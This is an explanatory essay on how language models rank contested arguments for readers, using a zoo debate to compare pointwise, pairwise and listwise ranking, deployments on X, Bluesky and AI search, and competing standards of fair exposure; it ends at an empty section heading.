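# Viewpoint and style bias when language models rank contested arguments for human readers

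## How language models come to rank arguments for people

A large language model is a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on such models. Besides writing text, these models can rank it. Given a hundred posts and an instruction, a model can return the ten that fit the instruction best, in order. Social networks, search products and news assistants now use this ability to help decide what people see first. Some of the material they rank is argument about contested questions, meaning questions that informed people disagree on and that facts alone do not settle.

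A ranker is any system that orders a set of texts for a reader. It has a stance bias if it tends to place arguments for one side above equally good arguments for the other. A ranker can also favour a style of writing, whatever the text claims. If the two sides write differently, this may tilt the list towards one of them, even if the ranker has no preference for that side's conclusion.

### Ten arguments about zoos

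A search for arguments on the question "Should zoos exist?" might return ten relevant results, eight for and two against. The eight arguments for zoos are that they breed endangered species, keep a reserve population in case the wild one dies out, pay for conservation abroad, let biologists study animals up close, shelter injured animals that could not survive on their own, teach children about wildlife, give people who will never afford a safari a chance to see an elephant, and bring jobs to their towns. The two objections are that confinement makes wild animals suffer, and that nobody has the right to put a healthy animal on display for entertainment.

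The example is invented, and the eight-to-two split is not evidence of which side is right. A pool can be lopsided because more people hold one view, because one side publishes more, or because the search terms happened to match one side's vocabulary.

An argument's stance is the side it takes, which can be for, against or neutral. Its style is the way the author puts it, including length, layout, tone and rhetorical devices. The first objection could read "Large carnivores in captivity frequently display repetitive behaviour indicative of poor welfare" or "Ever watched a tiger pace the same ten feet for an hour? That's no life." Both versions take the same stance and make roughly the same point, but the second opens with a question to the reader and describes a scene. They also differ in register, which is the level and variety of language. The first is formal and the second is colloquial,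 and a third author might write in dialect. Breaking the formal version into bullet points would change its style but not its register.

Exposure is the share of readers' attention that a text, or a side, can expect from its places in the list. To put a number on it one has to assume how attention falls off. Say the second place gets half the attention of the first, the third place a third, and so on down to a tenth. If the two objections to zoos stand first and second, they collect 51% of all attention, although they make up 20% of the pool. At the bottom of the list they collect 7%. Third and fourth place would give them almost exactly 20%. (Whether 20% is the right target is a separate question, and a hard one.)

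### Retrieving, then ranking

Running the most accurate model on every stored text would take too much computation, so most systems work in two main stages. A retriever searches the whole store quickly and roughly to collect a candidate pool of texts that might be relevant. A ranker then orders the pool.

AT Protocol's *MySky*, a September 2026 description of a feed on the social network Bluesky, gives typical numbers. The first stage cuts millions of posts to a few thousand, the second ranks those by some definition of value, and a final step makes adjustments, such as stopping one person or topic from filling the feed. MySky's retriever draws on accounts the user follows, posts those accounts liked, subjects the user has shown interest in, and posts popular across the network.

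The rough first search commonly turns the user and each post into long lists of numbers, then fetches the posts whose numbers best match the user's. X (2026) describes this method in the notes to the published code of its "For You" feed, which uses it to find posts from accounts the user does not follow. Posts from followed accounts come from a separate store, and the ranker orders the two groups together.

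On a contested question, the retriever can skew the final list before the ranker runs. Here it fixed the split at eight to two. If the web also holds a strong third objection to zoos and the retriever missed it, the ranker cannot add it. A lopsided list may therefore come from a fair ranker working on a lopsided pool, and someone who sees only the list cannot tell whether the retriever or the ranker caused the imbalance.

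### Three ways to make a model rank

The simplest method is to score each text alone, which researchers call pointwise ranking. The model reads one argument about zoos, gives it a mark from 1 to 10, then does the same for the next, without reference to the first. Ten arguments take ten readings, and sorting them by mark produces the list. MySky's developers plan to use a language model that takes one post and a prompt and returns a relevance score, so that users can describe the feed they want in their own words. X's ranker, a different kind of model, also scores posts separately. Its designers block posts from influencing one another, so that a post's score does not depend on the others in the batch.

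That independence makes scores consistent and lets X store and reuse them. It also means that an argument for zoos gets the same score even if seven others have already scored highly. Any balance between the sides has to come from a later step, and the later steps in use mostly adjust for other things. X, for example, lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, but this would not affect eight posts in favour of zoos by eight different authors. Coarse marks can also produce ties, with several arguments all getting a 7 and their order left to chance or a tie-breaking rule.

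In pairwise ranking, the model compares two arguments and picks the better one. People, at least, often find comparing easier than marking, and it forces a choice between arguments that would get the same mark. But the number of comparisons grows quickly. Ten arguments form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Running each pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the text that comes first, doubles the total. The simplest way to turn the choices into a ranking is to count wins, but the choices can be inconsistent. For example, the model may pick the breeding argument over the one about schoolchildren, the one about schoolchildren over the one about the suffering of tigers, and the one about the suffering of tigers over the one about breeding.

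Listwise ranking puts the whole pool into one prompt and asks for an order, or for the best few. *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) used this method to audit feed ranking, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each picking ten posts out of a hundred from the text alone. Listwise ranking takes little compute, and it is the only one of the three methods in which the model sees all the texts together. The model could therefore detect that five of the arguments for zoos overlap, or follow an instruction to represent both sides. But it also has to keep track of a long prompt, and it may favour a text because of its position in that prompt, a fault known as position bias.

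Real systems mix these methods. A developer might score a thousand posts one by one, then have a model order only the top twenty as a list. The same model can rank the same ten zoo arguments differently under different methods.

### Where models do this now

X is the largest case and the easiest to misdescribe. Pagan and colleagues trace it to October 2025, when Elon Musk announced that X would hand its whole ranking system to Grok, the language model of his company xAI, and have it process more than 100 million posts a day. By November, they report, Grok was ranking both the "For You" and the "Following" feeds. This suggests a chatbot that reads posts and judges them. The code that X has published shows something else, at least for "For You". The ranker there borrows its architecture from Grok-1, an early version of the model, but its job is to predict from a user's past likes, replies and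 shares what that user will do with each post. The notes list fifteen possible actions, and the score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The formula gives positive weights to likes, replies and reposts, and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. It has no term for the quality of an argument. A post against zoos rises in a reader's feed if the model predicts that the reader will respond to it.

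How much outsiders can learn from the code is in dispute. X first released this version in January 2026. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, found that it contained no numerical weights and no trained model. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the same month, adds that Grok's exact role was unclear and that X probably runs a specialised model rather than the published one. The institute's researcher Gregor Wiedemann argues that political preferences, which were visible in earlier versions of the code, are now contained in a model that has learned what draws attention. He expects this to favour populist and right-wing posts. That prediction is expert opinion, not measurement, but his point about the code holds whichever side gains. A learned preference cannot be read from a formula, so auditors have to observe what the ranker does. In May 2026 X added a small trained model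 that outsiders can run. It helps them study how the system works but is much less useful for studying the feeds people actually get.

In October 2026 Musk outlined new models for X that better predict how long people view a post and whether they finish reading it, though IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) noted that X had not explained the rollout or how much the new signals would count. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a more recent reading of the public code by a user named Mick, puts the weight of a like at 0.708 and that of "not interested" at −55.72. If he is right, a 1% chance that a reader will mark a post "not interested" cancels a 79% chance that the same reader will like it, and an argument could rank lower for readers who dislike its side without anyone intending that. Mick also found that a spam check run by Grok now labels posts that fish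 for replies, and that X looks up these labels when it builds a feed, but he could not confirm that they already change the ranking. His reading is a weaker source than X's own notes, but it suggests a second way a language model could affect ranking, by reading posts and attaching labels that the ranker then uses.

Grok has a more direct role in Custom Timelines, topic feeds that X introduced in April 2026. According to Social Media Today, X said that Grok analyses every post and filters the relevant ones into each topic. MacRumors' *X Rolls Out AI-Powered Custom Timelines for Premium Users* (2026) reported that the feeds covered more than 75 topics and were at first available only to paying users on iOS.

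Bluesky's Attie, a separate app that appeared in spring 2026, runs on Anthropic's Claude. Engadget's *Bluesky's next product is an AI assistant* reported at launch that users describe the posts they want and a coding agent builds the feed. If someone asked for "thoughtful posts about whether zoos should exist", the model would have to turn "thoughtful" into rules or searches, and its preferences may affect the feed at that step even if it never reads the individual posts. Attie has since expanded beyond feeds, as heise online's *Bluesky bohrt KI-Tool „Attie“ auf* (2026) reported in October, but it remains an experiment. In *On Attie, atproto, and AI*, dame.is, a developer on the same network, wrote at the end of that month that reactions to the update were mixed and that neither the worst fears nor the best hopes about the tool had come true. MySky, which had over 60,000 daily users in September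 2026, so far ranks posts by predicted engagement and constructiveness, with equal weight by default. Its language-model scorer was not yet in use.

AI search and chatbots that list news make the ranking harder to see. The assistant searches the web, retrieves and ranks sources, and writes an answer from the ones it kept. A person who asks about zoos gets a paragraph and a few links, but doesn't see which sources the assistant left out. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) estimate that between 1.3% and 5% of all chatbot queries seek news. They put ChatGPT's traffic at 2.5 billion messages a day, so if that estimate carries over, ChatGPT would handle roughly 30 to 125 million news requests daily.

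Ranking newspaper comments or responses to public consultations is a simpler form of the same task. The pool is whatever people sent in, so there may be no retriever. A language model can score the submissions, order them, or group them by theme and pick one to represent each group. An official with one afternoon to go through four thousand letters about a proposed ban on zoos is unlikely to read those ranked near the bottom.

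### Stating, writing and selecting

A model can reveal a leaning about zoos in three ways. It can state an opinion when asked whether zoos should exist, write arguments when asked for an essay, or choose which argument to put first when given ten by other people. Public discussion of "biased AI" tends not to distinguish between these three, and much of the research on political bias in language models has studied stated opinions, by giving models political questionnaires.

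A model's answers to a questionnaire are not enough to predict how it will rank arguments. A model can decline to say whether zoos should exist, but if it ranks ten arguments about them, it has to put one first. Training a chatbot to withhold its opinions therefore does not necessarily make its rankings even-handed. Ranking prompts also call for a judgement of how informative or engaging each argument is, and a model that favours zoos may well judge the tiger argument, which it disagrees with, to be the best written of the ten. Conversely, a model with no detectable opinion about zoos might prefer formal prose and so promote whichever side has more academics. Pagan and colleagues found something similar in their feed audit, where the models' picks leaned towards authors on one political side although the models were not told who the authors were.

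Other parts of the system also affect the ranking. The retriever selects the pool of arguments, an engagement model may supply the scores, and a last step may reorder the result. These parts can dilute a bias in the language model or introduce one that the model doesn't have.

Some evidence suggests that the political views a language model states may not match the leaning of the sources it selects. Minici and colleagues cite earlier work in which 14 of 15 political tests placed ChatGPT on the left. In their own audit, from May 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o-Mini with web search gave more room to right-leaning news outlets than Google News did, a difference that nobody would have predicted from the test results alone. This evidence is limited because the tests covered other versions of the model and an outlet's leaning is not the stance of each article. Google News is also a doubtful neutral baseline,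 since a previous audit had found a left-leaning bias in Google's own choice of news. A model could therefore surface more right-leaning outlets than Google and still lean left overall.

Writing arguments falls somewhere between stating a view and ranking other people's arguments. A model that writes a long, vivid case for zoos and a dutiful one against them shows a leaning, even if its stated position is neutral. But the model wrote both cases itself, whereas a ranker compares texts by many different people, which vary in length, polish and dialect. AI search involves both ranking and writing, because the assistant first selects sources and then writes the summary that most people will read instead of them. Auditors who checked only the links could find that one of five sources objected to zoos, which fairly reflected the pool, and miss that the summary had left out the objection.

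## Deciding what a fair ranking would be

An auditor who finds both objections to zoos at the bottom of a list needs a standard for where they should have been before calling the ranker biased. At least six standards are defensible: equal space for each side, space in proportion to each side's share of the arguments in the pool, space in proportion to the evidence for each side, ranking by quality regardless of side, coverage of every reasonable view, and whatever the reader asked for. A ranker that meets one of these standards will often fail another.

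### Six top fives from one pool

Suppose the reader sees only five of the ten zoo arguments, and attention falls off down the list as before. The comparison also uses two invented rankings. In the first, a panel of readers scored the arguments for quality, and the order from best to worst was breeding, research, funding, suffering, education, reserve population, rights, rescue, access and jobs. ("Rights" is the objection to displaying healthy animals, "rescue" the shelter for injured ones, and "access" the chance to see an elephant without a safari.) In the second, a review of the evidence found most support for the claim about suffering, followed by research, rescue, breeding and the reserve population.

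| Standard | Top five, with objections to zoos in italics | Attention the objections get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal space for each side | *suffering*, breeding, research, funding, *rights* | 53% |
| In proportion to the pool | breeding, *suffering*, research, funding, education | 22% |
| In proportion to the evidence | *suffering*, research, rescue, breeding, reserve population | 44% |
| Quality, ignoring sides | breeding, research, funding, *suffering*, education | 11% |
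| Every reasonable view | breeding, research, *suffering*, *rights*, rescue | 26% |
| The choice of a reader who asked what zoos do for conservation | breeding, research, funding, reserve population, rescue | 0% |

Different marks or a different review would change the rows, but the spread, from nothing to just over half, comes from one pool and one set of marks. The second and fourth lists contain the same five arguments, yet moving "suffering" from fourth place to second doubles the attention its side gets. An auditor who only counted arguments would miss this difference.

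### Equal space or proportional space

Giving both sides equal space in a ranking is like giving both speakers in a debate ten minutes, whichever way the audience leans. It suits readers who have not made up their minds, and neither side can gain more space by publishing more.

The classic argument for hearing the other side is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought that people who know only their own side of a question know little even of that side, because they cannot say why the opposing reasons fail. He also thought they should hear those reasons from people who believe them and defend them in earnest, not just from their own teachers. By that standard, texts by real opponents of zoos are better than a chatbot's summary of what opponents think. Mill even held that if either of two opinions deserves special encouragement, it is the one in the minority at the time. But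 he had no reason to consider how much of a five-item list each side should fill, and one good objection to zoos might have satisfied him.

Giving each side equal space also requires someone to decide how many sides there are. Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju (2020), in *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics*, used the same question, "Should zoos exist?", and placed viewpoints on a seven-point scale. The scale runs from people who want every zoo closed as soon as possible to people who want more zoos. In between are people who dislike zoos but think they benefit society, and people who see the benefits but oppose zoos overall. Whoever draws up the scale decides how much space moderates get, since two sides would each get half the list, while seven viewpoints cannot all fit in a list of five.

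A ranking that is fair to each side can also be unfair to individual arguments. *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023) illustrates this with a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If the newspaper draws lots among the candidates, each has the same chance, but the Republicans together have twice the chance of the Democrats. If it draws lots between the parties first, the parties have equal chances, but each Democrat has a one in four chance and each Republican only one in eight. The newspaper can't give equal chances to both the parties and the candidates. The gap between individual chances is wider in the zoo pool, where a lottery for first place that is fair to the two sides gives each objection a 25% chance and each argument in favour about 6%.

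A ranking can also treat every text alike and give each viewpoint space in proportion to its share of the pool. Researchers call this principle statistical parity, and for Draws and colleagues a ranking meets it when a text's viewpoint has no influence on its position. They estimate this by comparing the mix of views near the top of the list with the mix in the whole list. If a fifth of the texts in the pool object to zoos, about a fifth of those near the top should too. This is convenient for an audit because the auditor doesn't need an opinion about zoos to catch a ranker that pushes one side down.

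But statistical parity assumes that the mix of views in the pool is fair. If a campaign posted thirty reworded copies of the tiger argument, the objections would go from 2 texts in 10 to 32 in 40, and parity would require giving them 80% of the space. A ranker that reproduced the skew of a bad retriever would also get a perfect score. And if the objections to zoos were better argued, ranking them higher for their quality would count as bias. So statistical parity is a good check on whether the ranker adds a bias of its own, but it can't show that the resulting list is balanced.

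### Due weight and the charge of false balance

When one side has much better evidence, equal space misleads, because a reader who sees two arguments on each side may conclude that informed people are evenly split. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) list this as a drawback of presenting opposing views equally. They call it "both-sidesism", and journalists usually call it false balance. They add that the quality of information can differ between political camps, so making a system more neutral may mean including worse sources.

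The usual remedy is due weight, a term used in Wikipedia's editing rules. Each view gets as much space as the evidence, or the opinion of qualified people, supports. If nine out of ten good studies found that children remember nothing from a zoo visit, the education argument should rank lower, however many people post it. Due weight can also help a minority view, as in the table, where "suffering" ranks first because the invented review found it the best supported of the ten claims.

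It also removes "rights" from the list, which is harder to defend. No study can show whether it is acceptable to display a healthy animal for entertainment. People who think it wrong whatever the benefits get no space, however good their argument is. Experts are also hard to choose. The people who know most about captive tigers include the people who keep them, and specialists in a field may share political views that their evidence does not support.

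A narrower version avoids most of these problems by applying due weight only to the factual claims inside an argument and using some other standard to divide space between values. An argument that rests on a false claim then drops in the ranking, whichever side it is on. The auditor must still decide how much space the objections should get in total, but this version answers the charge of false balance where it is strongest.

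### Quality alone, or every view

Ranking arguments by quality, regardless of stance, is appealing because all authors compete on the same terms and the reader gets the five best arguments. If one side argues better, it deserves its success.

If "rights" missed the top five by a tenth of a point, that small difference in marks has removed half of the opposition from view. The five best arguments may also overlap, as breeding and the reserve population do. Quality is partly a matter of taste, too. Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, shows that people with different ideas of democracy want different tones from political writing, some measured and impartial, others emotional or deliberately provocative. She quotes the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who thought that a standard of civility can favour the speech of middle-aged, educated white men. Whether the formal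 version of the tiger argument beats "That's no life" therefore depends on the taste applied. A model may also give higher marks to arguments that match the opinions it tends to express, and an auditor needs separate tests to detect this.

Coverage gives every reasonable view a place, which avoids having to choose between arguments with similar marks. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. Fisher and colleagues use a closely related term, "reasonable pluralism", from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that people in a free society will always hold conflicting views that are each reasonable. A reader with little time learns more from five different considerations than from three versions of the conservation case. Helberger makes a similar point by quoting the free-speech theorist Alexander Meiklejohn,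 who thought it matters less that everybody speaks than that everything worth saying gets said.

The ten zoo arguments express roughly six views: that zoos protect species, rescue individual animals, add to knowledge, benefit people, cause suffering and violate rights. A list of five can't include all six, and the table omits the benefit to people because the arguments for it had the lowest marks. Someone else might group the ten arguments into four views, or into eight. Rawls deliberately left the word "reasonable" vague, as Fisher and colleagues note, and that vagueness is less useful to a developer than to a philosopher. The pool may also lack a view, such as the proposal to close ordinary zoos but keep breeding centres.

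Coverage is also a poor measure of emphasis. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) studied emphasis in answers that models write themselves. A professional debater wrote 243 key points on 28 contested topics, with up to seven for each side of a topic. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Kimi K3, answered neutrally worded questions at several lengths. Even with 1,000 words, no model asserted more than 58.4% of the key points. All eight leaned libertarian on social topics and left on economic ones, both in the points they included and in those they kept when space was short or gave the most words to. One answer by Grok 4 raised both sides of a question about abolition and then dismissed the arguments in favour.

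A ranked list can do the same thing by including both objections to zoos but putting them last. The debater's list in this study contained 41 economic points for the left and 36 for the right, so a model that treated them all alike would have seemed to lean slightly left. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan calculated that baseline and reported how far each model departed from it. Anyone who audits for coverage will need to do something similar, because any list of reasonable views reflects the choices of whoever compiled it.

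### Leaving it to the reader

Under the remaining standard, readers decide. One defence of it came out of a legal argument about Google. In June 2006, a change to Google's search algorithm dropped Foundem, a small British price-comparison site, from the top three results to a rank in the seventies. Yahoo and Microsoft still ranked it highly. According to Phillips-Brown, Foundem's founders responded by starting a campaign for "search neutrality", the idea that search engines should treat websites even-handedly.

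In *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010), the law professor James Grimmelmann found eight different meanings of neutrality in the campaign's literature and rejected all of them as a basis for regulation. His 2011 post of the same title gives three examples. He argues that equal treatment of websites makes no sense because people use a search engine to tell websites apart, that relevance is too vague for a regulator to enforce, and that a rule requiring search engines to return only objectively good results would dictate what users may see. He was also unpersuaded by Foundem's success on Yahoo, since Yahoo had a different opinion of the site.

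In remarks quoted by Goldman (2011) in *Grimmelmann on “Search Neutrality”*, Grimmelmann says that anyone who wants Google to steer users towards views unlike the users' own has abandoned neutrality and is claiming that some results are objectively correct. He thinks a search engine is best understood as an adviser to the user, a position he developed later in *Speech Engines*. There he rejects descriptions of a search engine as a neutral pipe or an opinionated editor, because both treat users as a passive audience. A reader who asks what zoos do for conservation should get arguments about conservation, and a list without objections is then the right answer.

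This is convincing for readers who know what they want, but Phillips-Brown replies that many do not. His example is a child who searches for "hurricanes" out of curiosity, with no particular aspect in mind. Her purpose does not settle whether a page about how storms form should rank above one about Hurricane Katrina. Someone who types "Should zoos exist?" may be in the same position, in which case the developer's default settings determine the order. People also do not always choose what helps them think. Fisher and colleagues cite several studies in which people preferred models that reinforced their own views. A ranker that learns from clicks will show a zoo enthusiast more arguments in favor of zoos, and it is not obvious that the enthusiast has chosen this in any sense that deserves respect. An explicit request is better evidence of what a reader has chosen than a history of likes.

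Grimmelmann also argued only against legal duties for search engines, and an auditor who publishes a measurement imposes no duty on anyone. But the auditor still has to answer his question about who decides which results are correct, and that requires disclosing the standard.

### Whether neutrality is possible at all

Phillips-Brown agrees with Grimmelmann that a neutral search engine cannot exist, but disagrees that this makes complaints of bias confused. He defines neutrality relative to an aim, so a search engine that aims at relevance is neutral only if relevance alone affects the order. But relevance has several dimensions, such as how closely a page fits the topic, how popular it is and how much information it contains, and there is no correct formula for weighing them against each other. The developer therefore has to use some other value to set the weights. The same is true of "quality"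 in the zoo ranking, where somebody must decide how much weight to give evidence relative to clarity or originality.

Phillips-Brown says an outside value can complement the aim of relevance or override it. It complements relevance when it settles how to weigh the dimensions of relevance, which is unavoidable, though people can still object to the particular value. It overrides relevance when it puts a less relevant page above a more relevant one. The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for placing its own shopping service above rivals. Phillips-Brown treats that placement as a case of overriding, and it was entirely avoidable. A zoo company that ran the ranker and moved the tiger argument down to protect ticket sales would also be overriding relevance.

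To use this result, an auditor takes the developer's stated purpose for the ranker and looks for anything that defeats it. If that purpose is to rank arguments by quality, the side an argument takes should not affect its rank. The weakness of this approach is that developers choose their own aims. Phillips-Brown imagines a search engine that secretly serves a political party. Burying bad news about the party is biased relative to the engine's stated aim of relevance, but not relative to its intended aim. Auditors should therefore name the aim they are testing against, and ask separately whether that aim is a good one.

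Fisher and colleagues also conclude that neutrality is impossible, but for different reasons. They argue that no point between left and right is neutral, because moderation is also a political position. Doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. Even the case for neutrality relies on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everybody ranks first. Nobody can fully verify neutrality either, because intentions are hidden and consequences are uncertain. They also give a technical reason, which is that models learn from data that reflects the biases of the people who wrote and selected it.

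These arguments show that no ranking is neutral in every respect. But Fisher and colleagues, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, treat neutrality as a matter of degree, so one ranking can still be more neutral than another. They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, most of which were designed for a chatbot's own answers and fit a ranker only in part. For instance, a ranker that has to return a list can't refuse. Labelling bias suits a ranker better, since a platform could show which side each argument takes.

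Two of their proposals pull in opposite directions when a developer applies them to ranking. Under "uniform neutrality" a system gives roughly the same output whatever it knows about the user, which they write as

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

Here M is the system, x is the request, and K and L are two different sets of background information. Under this definition, a farmer and a vegan who both ask about zoos would get the same list. Under "reflective neutrality", each user gets a system that shares their leaning, so the two would get different lists. Fisher and colleagues rate the first as fair but weak on user control, and the second as strong on user control but weak on fairness. A company can call its ranker neutral under either definition, so an auditor learns very little from the word alone.

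### Four ideas of democracy, four lists

Asking what a ranking is for may be more productive than asking whether it is neutral. Media researchers usually discuss this question in terms of exposure diversity, the variety in what people see rather than in what is available. Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto (2018), in *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems*, treat exposure diversity as something developers can build in. Helberger (2019) finds that the kind of diversity a democracy needs depends on the kind of democracy.

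In the liberal model, groups compete for support and citizens mainly need to know enough to vote. Beyond that, they are free to read what they like. A liberal recommender follows users' interests and may give popular views more room. It need not represent all views equally, but it must not deliberately exclude an opinion, and users should be able to change its settings. If most readers like zoos, a list dominated by arguments for zoos is acceptable under this model.

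Under the participatory model, citizens should take an active part in politics, so a recommender has to show them every significant interest in society and encourage them to get involved. It is less clear how much room each interest should get. Helberger writes that equality matters more than proportionality in this tradition, but she also summarizes the model as requiring "inclusive and proportional representation" of the main viewpoints, so an auditor could not take a target percentage from it.

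In the deliberative model, people form their opinions by confronting reasons they had not considered. Helberger explicitly says that equality matters in this model and proportionality does not. The model also permits personalisation in which a recommender works out what a reader believes and shows the strongest challenge to it, so a zoo enthusiast would see "suffering" first and an animal-rights activist would see "breeding". The critical model gives prominence to marginalised and less popular voices. It might put both objections on top, but only if opponents of zoos lack power, and having two results out of ten in a search is not enough to show that they do.

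Each model also implies a different style. A deliberative recommender favours rational, impartial writing. A participatory one accepts emotional and even activist tones where they get people involved, and a critical one favours provocative and figurative writing. A ranker that promotes formal prose therefore meets the deliberative standard but fails the other two. A test for style bias, like a test for stance bias, depends on which standard is chosen.

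Helberger concludes that there is "no gold standard" and admits that nudging readers towards unfamiliar views raises awkward questions about manipulation. Others think her set of models is still too narrow. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* (2022) argues that research on news recommenders relies too heavily on liberal and deliberative theories and neglects agonism, the view that conflict between groups is a permanent and healthy part of politics. An agonistic list would highlight the disagreement about zoos without trying to soften it.

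This work was written for news organisations, which often have an editorial mission and can choose a model to match it. A public broadcaster might choose the deliberative model, while a social network keeps the liberal one. Fisher and colleagues suggest something similar, a range of systems whose different leanings balance one another. But this works only for people who use several systems, because someone who asks one chatbot about everything gets only that chatbot's standard.

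### What developers and the US government promise

The large AI companies have publicly committed to political fairness, and almost all of their commitments concern what a model writes in its own voice.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The principle in it closest to this subject is "Seek the truth together". As OpenAI summarises it, the model should help users make their own decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. OpenAI changes the document often. Its *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 update that clarified, among other things, how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another from October 29, with guidance on core values, human oversight and personalization.

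OpenAI has also turned this into a test. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions covering 100 topics, each from five political angles. Another model grades the answers for five faults, such as presenting political opinions as the model's own, echoing a user's charged language, or emphasising one side where several legitimate views exist. The GPT-5 models of that time scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, and OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias. But OpenAI excluded web search behaviour from the test because separate systems retrieve and select the sources, so the estimate doesn't cover bias in which articles on zoos ChatGPT retrieves and cites.

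In an update before the 2026 US midterm elections, Anthropic said that it trains Claude to give different political views "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor", a principle also included in its constitution for the model. The update presents this as a standard for Claude's responses, and it would be ambiguous if applied to ranking. A model could read all ten zoo arguments with equal care and still rank five from the same side at the top, or it could give each side equal space. The difference matters in practice because Bluesky's feed builder, Attie, runs on Claude, and a standard for responses doesn't specify what a balanced feed should contain.

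Elon Musk has said xAI's goal is a "maximally truth-seeking" Grok. In a debate about zoos, truth-seeking can settle whether tigers pace in captivity, but not whether an elephant's dignity matters more than a child's delight. Judging by its published code, X's "For You" feed ranks posts by predicted reactions rather than truth.

The US government has begun to set terms too. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its work on neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up a campaign against what it calls "woke AI". An executive order that Trump signed in July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only models that are "unbiased" and "truth-seeking", as quoted in Feedbagel's *Anthropic Details Efforts to Make Claude AI Politically Even-Handed*. The order covers only federal purchases, but changes that companies make to comply are likely to reach other users too. Under its rule on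 ideological neutrality, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

A ranking is an output, so the rule could plausibly apply to an agency that used a model to sort public comments on a zoo ban. It would forbid a deliberate tilt, but it would not obviously cover an unintended one, and it would not specify whether opponents of the ban should get half the space or a fifth. The rule's example of a dogma to avoid is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause mostly of the left. Fisher and colleagues' point that defining neutrality always involves taking a position applies to the rule as it does to the companies.

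None of these statements sets a standard for ranking arguments written by other people. OpenAI comes closest by treating "asymmetric coverage" as a fault, which could easily be extended to a list of sources. Until a developer does that, an auditor has no developer commitment to check a ranker against and has to use an outside standard.

### Contested questions and settled ones

Most of these standards assume that the question is open. On a question with a known answer, equal space, full coverage and relevance can all do harm. In December 2016 the top Google result for "did the Holocaust happen?" was a neo-Nazi site's page denying it. Google explained that its algorithms rank pages by relevance. Phillips-Brown thinks the page was relevant, because a denial bears on a question as much as a confirmation does. The fault lay in aiming for relevance alone. A search engine designed for both relevance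 and truth would rank such a page far down or leave it out, and Google soon stopped showing it.

For settled questions, accuracy comes first, and an auditor should not count the missing side as bias. This need not conflict with Mill, who wanted people to hear even the case against things that are true. He made an exception for mathematics, where all the argument is on one side. In natural science, he thought people should know why a rival theory, such as the theory that the sun goes round the earth, fails. Readers can learn this even if a ranking doesn't place the rival theory second.

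Many questions mix values and facts. "Should zoos exist?" is contested, but the arguments about it contain factual claims that research can check, such as whether a captive population has restored a wild one. Factual questions can also be unresolved. If nobody yet knows how much children learn from a visit, a fair list would include texts that disagree. What counts as settled can also change. Most geologists rejected continental drift in 1930 and accepted it by 1970, so a ranking based on a fixed list of questions settled in 1930 would have hidden the correct answer.

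Someone has to decide which questions are settled and which are contested, and each candidate has a weakness. Developers have a commercial interest in avoiding trouble. Experts have authority over facts but not values, and only when they agree. Governments may call a question settled because the answer suits them. Surveys can show that the public disagrees, but people also disagree about things that are well established. OpenAI's test refers to areas "where multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and the people who write the grader's instructions decide which viewpoints are legitimate.

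A ranker that treats a settled question as open misleads readers about the state of the evidence, while one that treats an open question as settled hides one side from people who may never learn it exists. The second mistake is harder for readers to notice, which is a reason to require stronger evidence before calling a question settled. An auditor can limit the damage by publishing the classification and the reasons for it, and by scoring doubtful cases both ways. The auditor should also tell readers if reclassifying one disputed topic would change the verdict on a ranker.

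## Choosing the questions and arguments to test with

A test for stance bias needs equally good arguments on both sides, and most of the work in building test material goes into making them equally good. The ten zoo arguments would therefore be a poor choice for an audit. Only two are objections, and the only evidence that those two are as good as the arguments they compete with comes from an invented panel.

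The questions have to be contested, since one side of a settled question may be missing from a ranking for good reason. Each question needs several arguments per side, preferably written by people who believed them. Each argument needs a stance label, so that the auditor can count sides, and a human rating of its quality. Stance and quality should be judged in separate tasks, because someone who labels a text as anti-zoo and rates its quality in the same task may let the stance affect the rating. A ranker that copied the raters' bias would then look fair.

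### Three kinds of quality

Researchers commonly divide argument quality into three dimensions, which *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) defines as follows. Logical quality depends on whether the reasons are believable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. Rhetorical quality is how well the argument persuades an audience, through credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, a fitting tone and a sensible order. Dialectical quality is how much the argument helps resolve the disagreement, including whether it answers the likely objections.

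The line about watching a tiger pace the same ten feet for an hour is rhetorically strong but logically weak, because one tiger cannot prove a claim about all zoos. The formal version, about repetitive behaviour in large carnivores, is more logical but duller to read. Both are dialectically weak because they don't address the zookeeper's claim that modern enclosures have solved the problem.

Arguments on two sides of a question can have the same average quality but differ in style. If opponents of zoos mostly write vivid appeals and supporters mostly cite studies, a model that ranks arguments higher for citing studies will favour zoos. An auditor who matched the sides only on overall quality would mistake this style bias for stance bias.

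### What researchers have already collected

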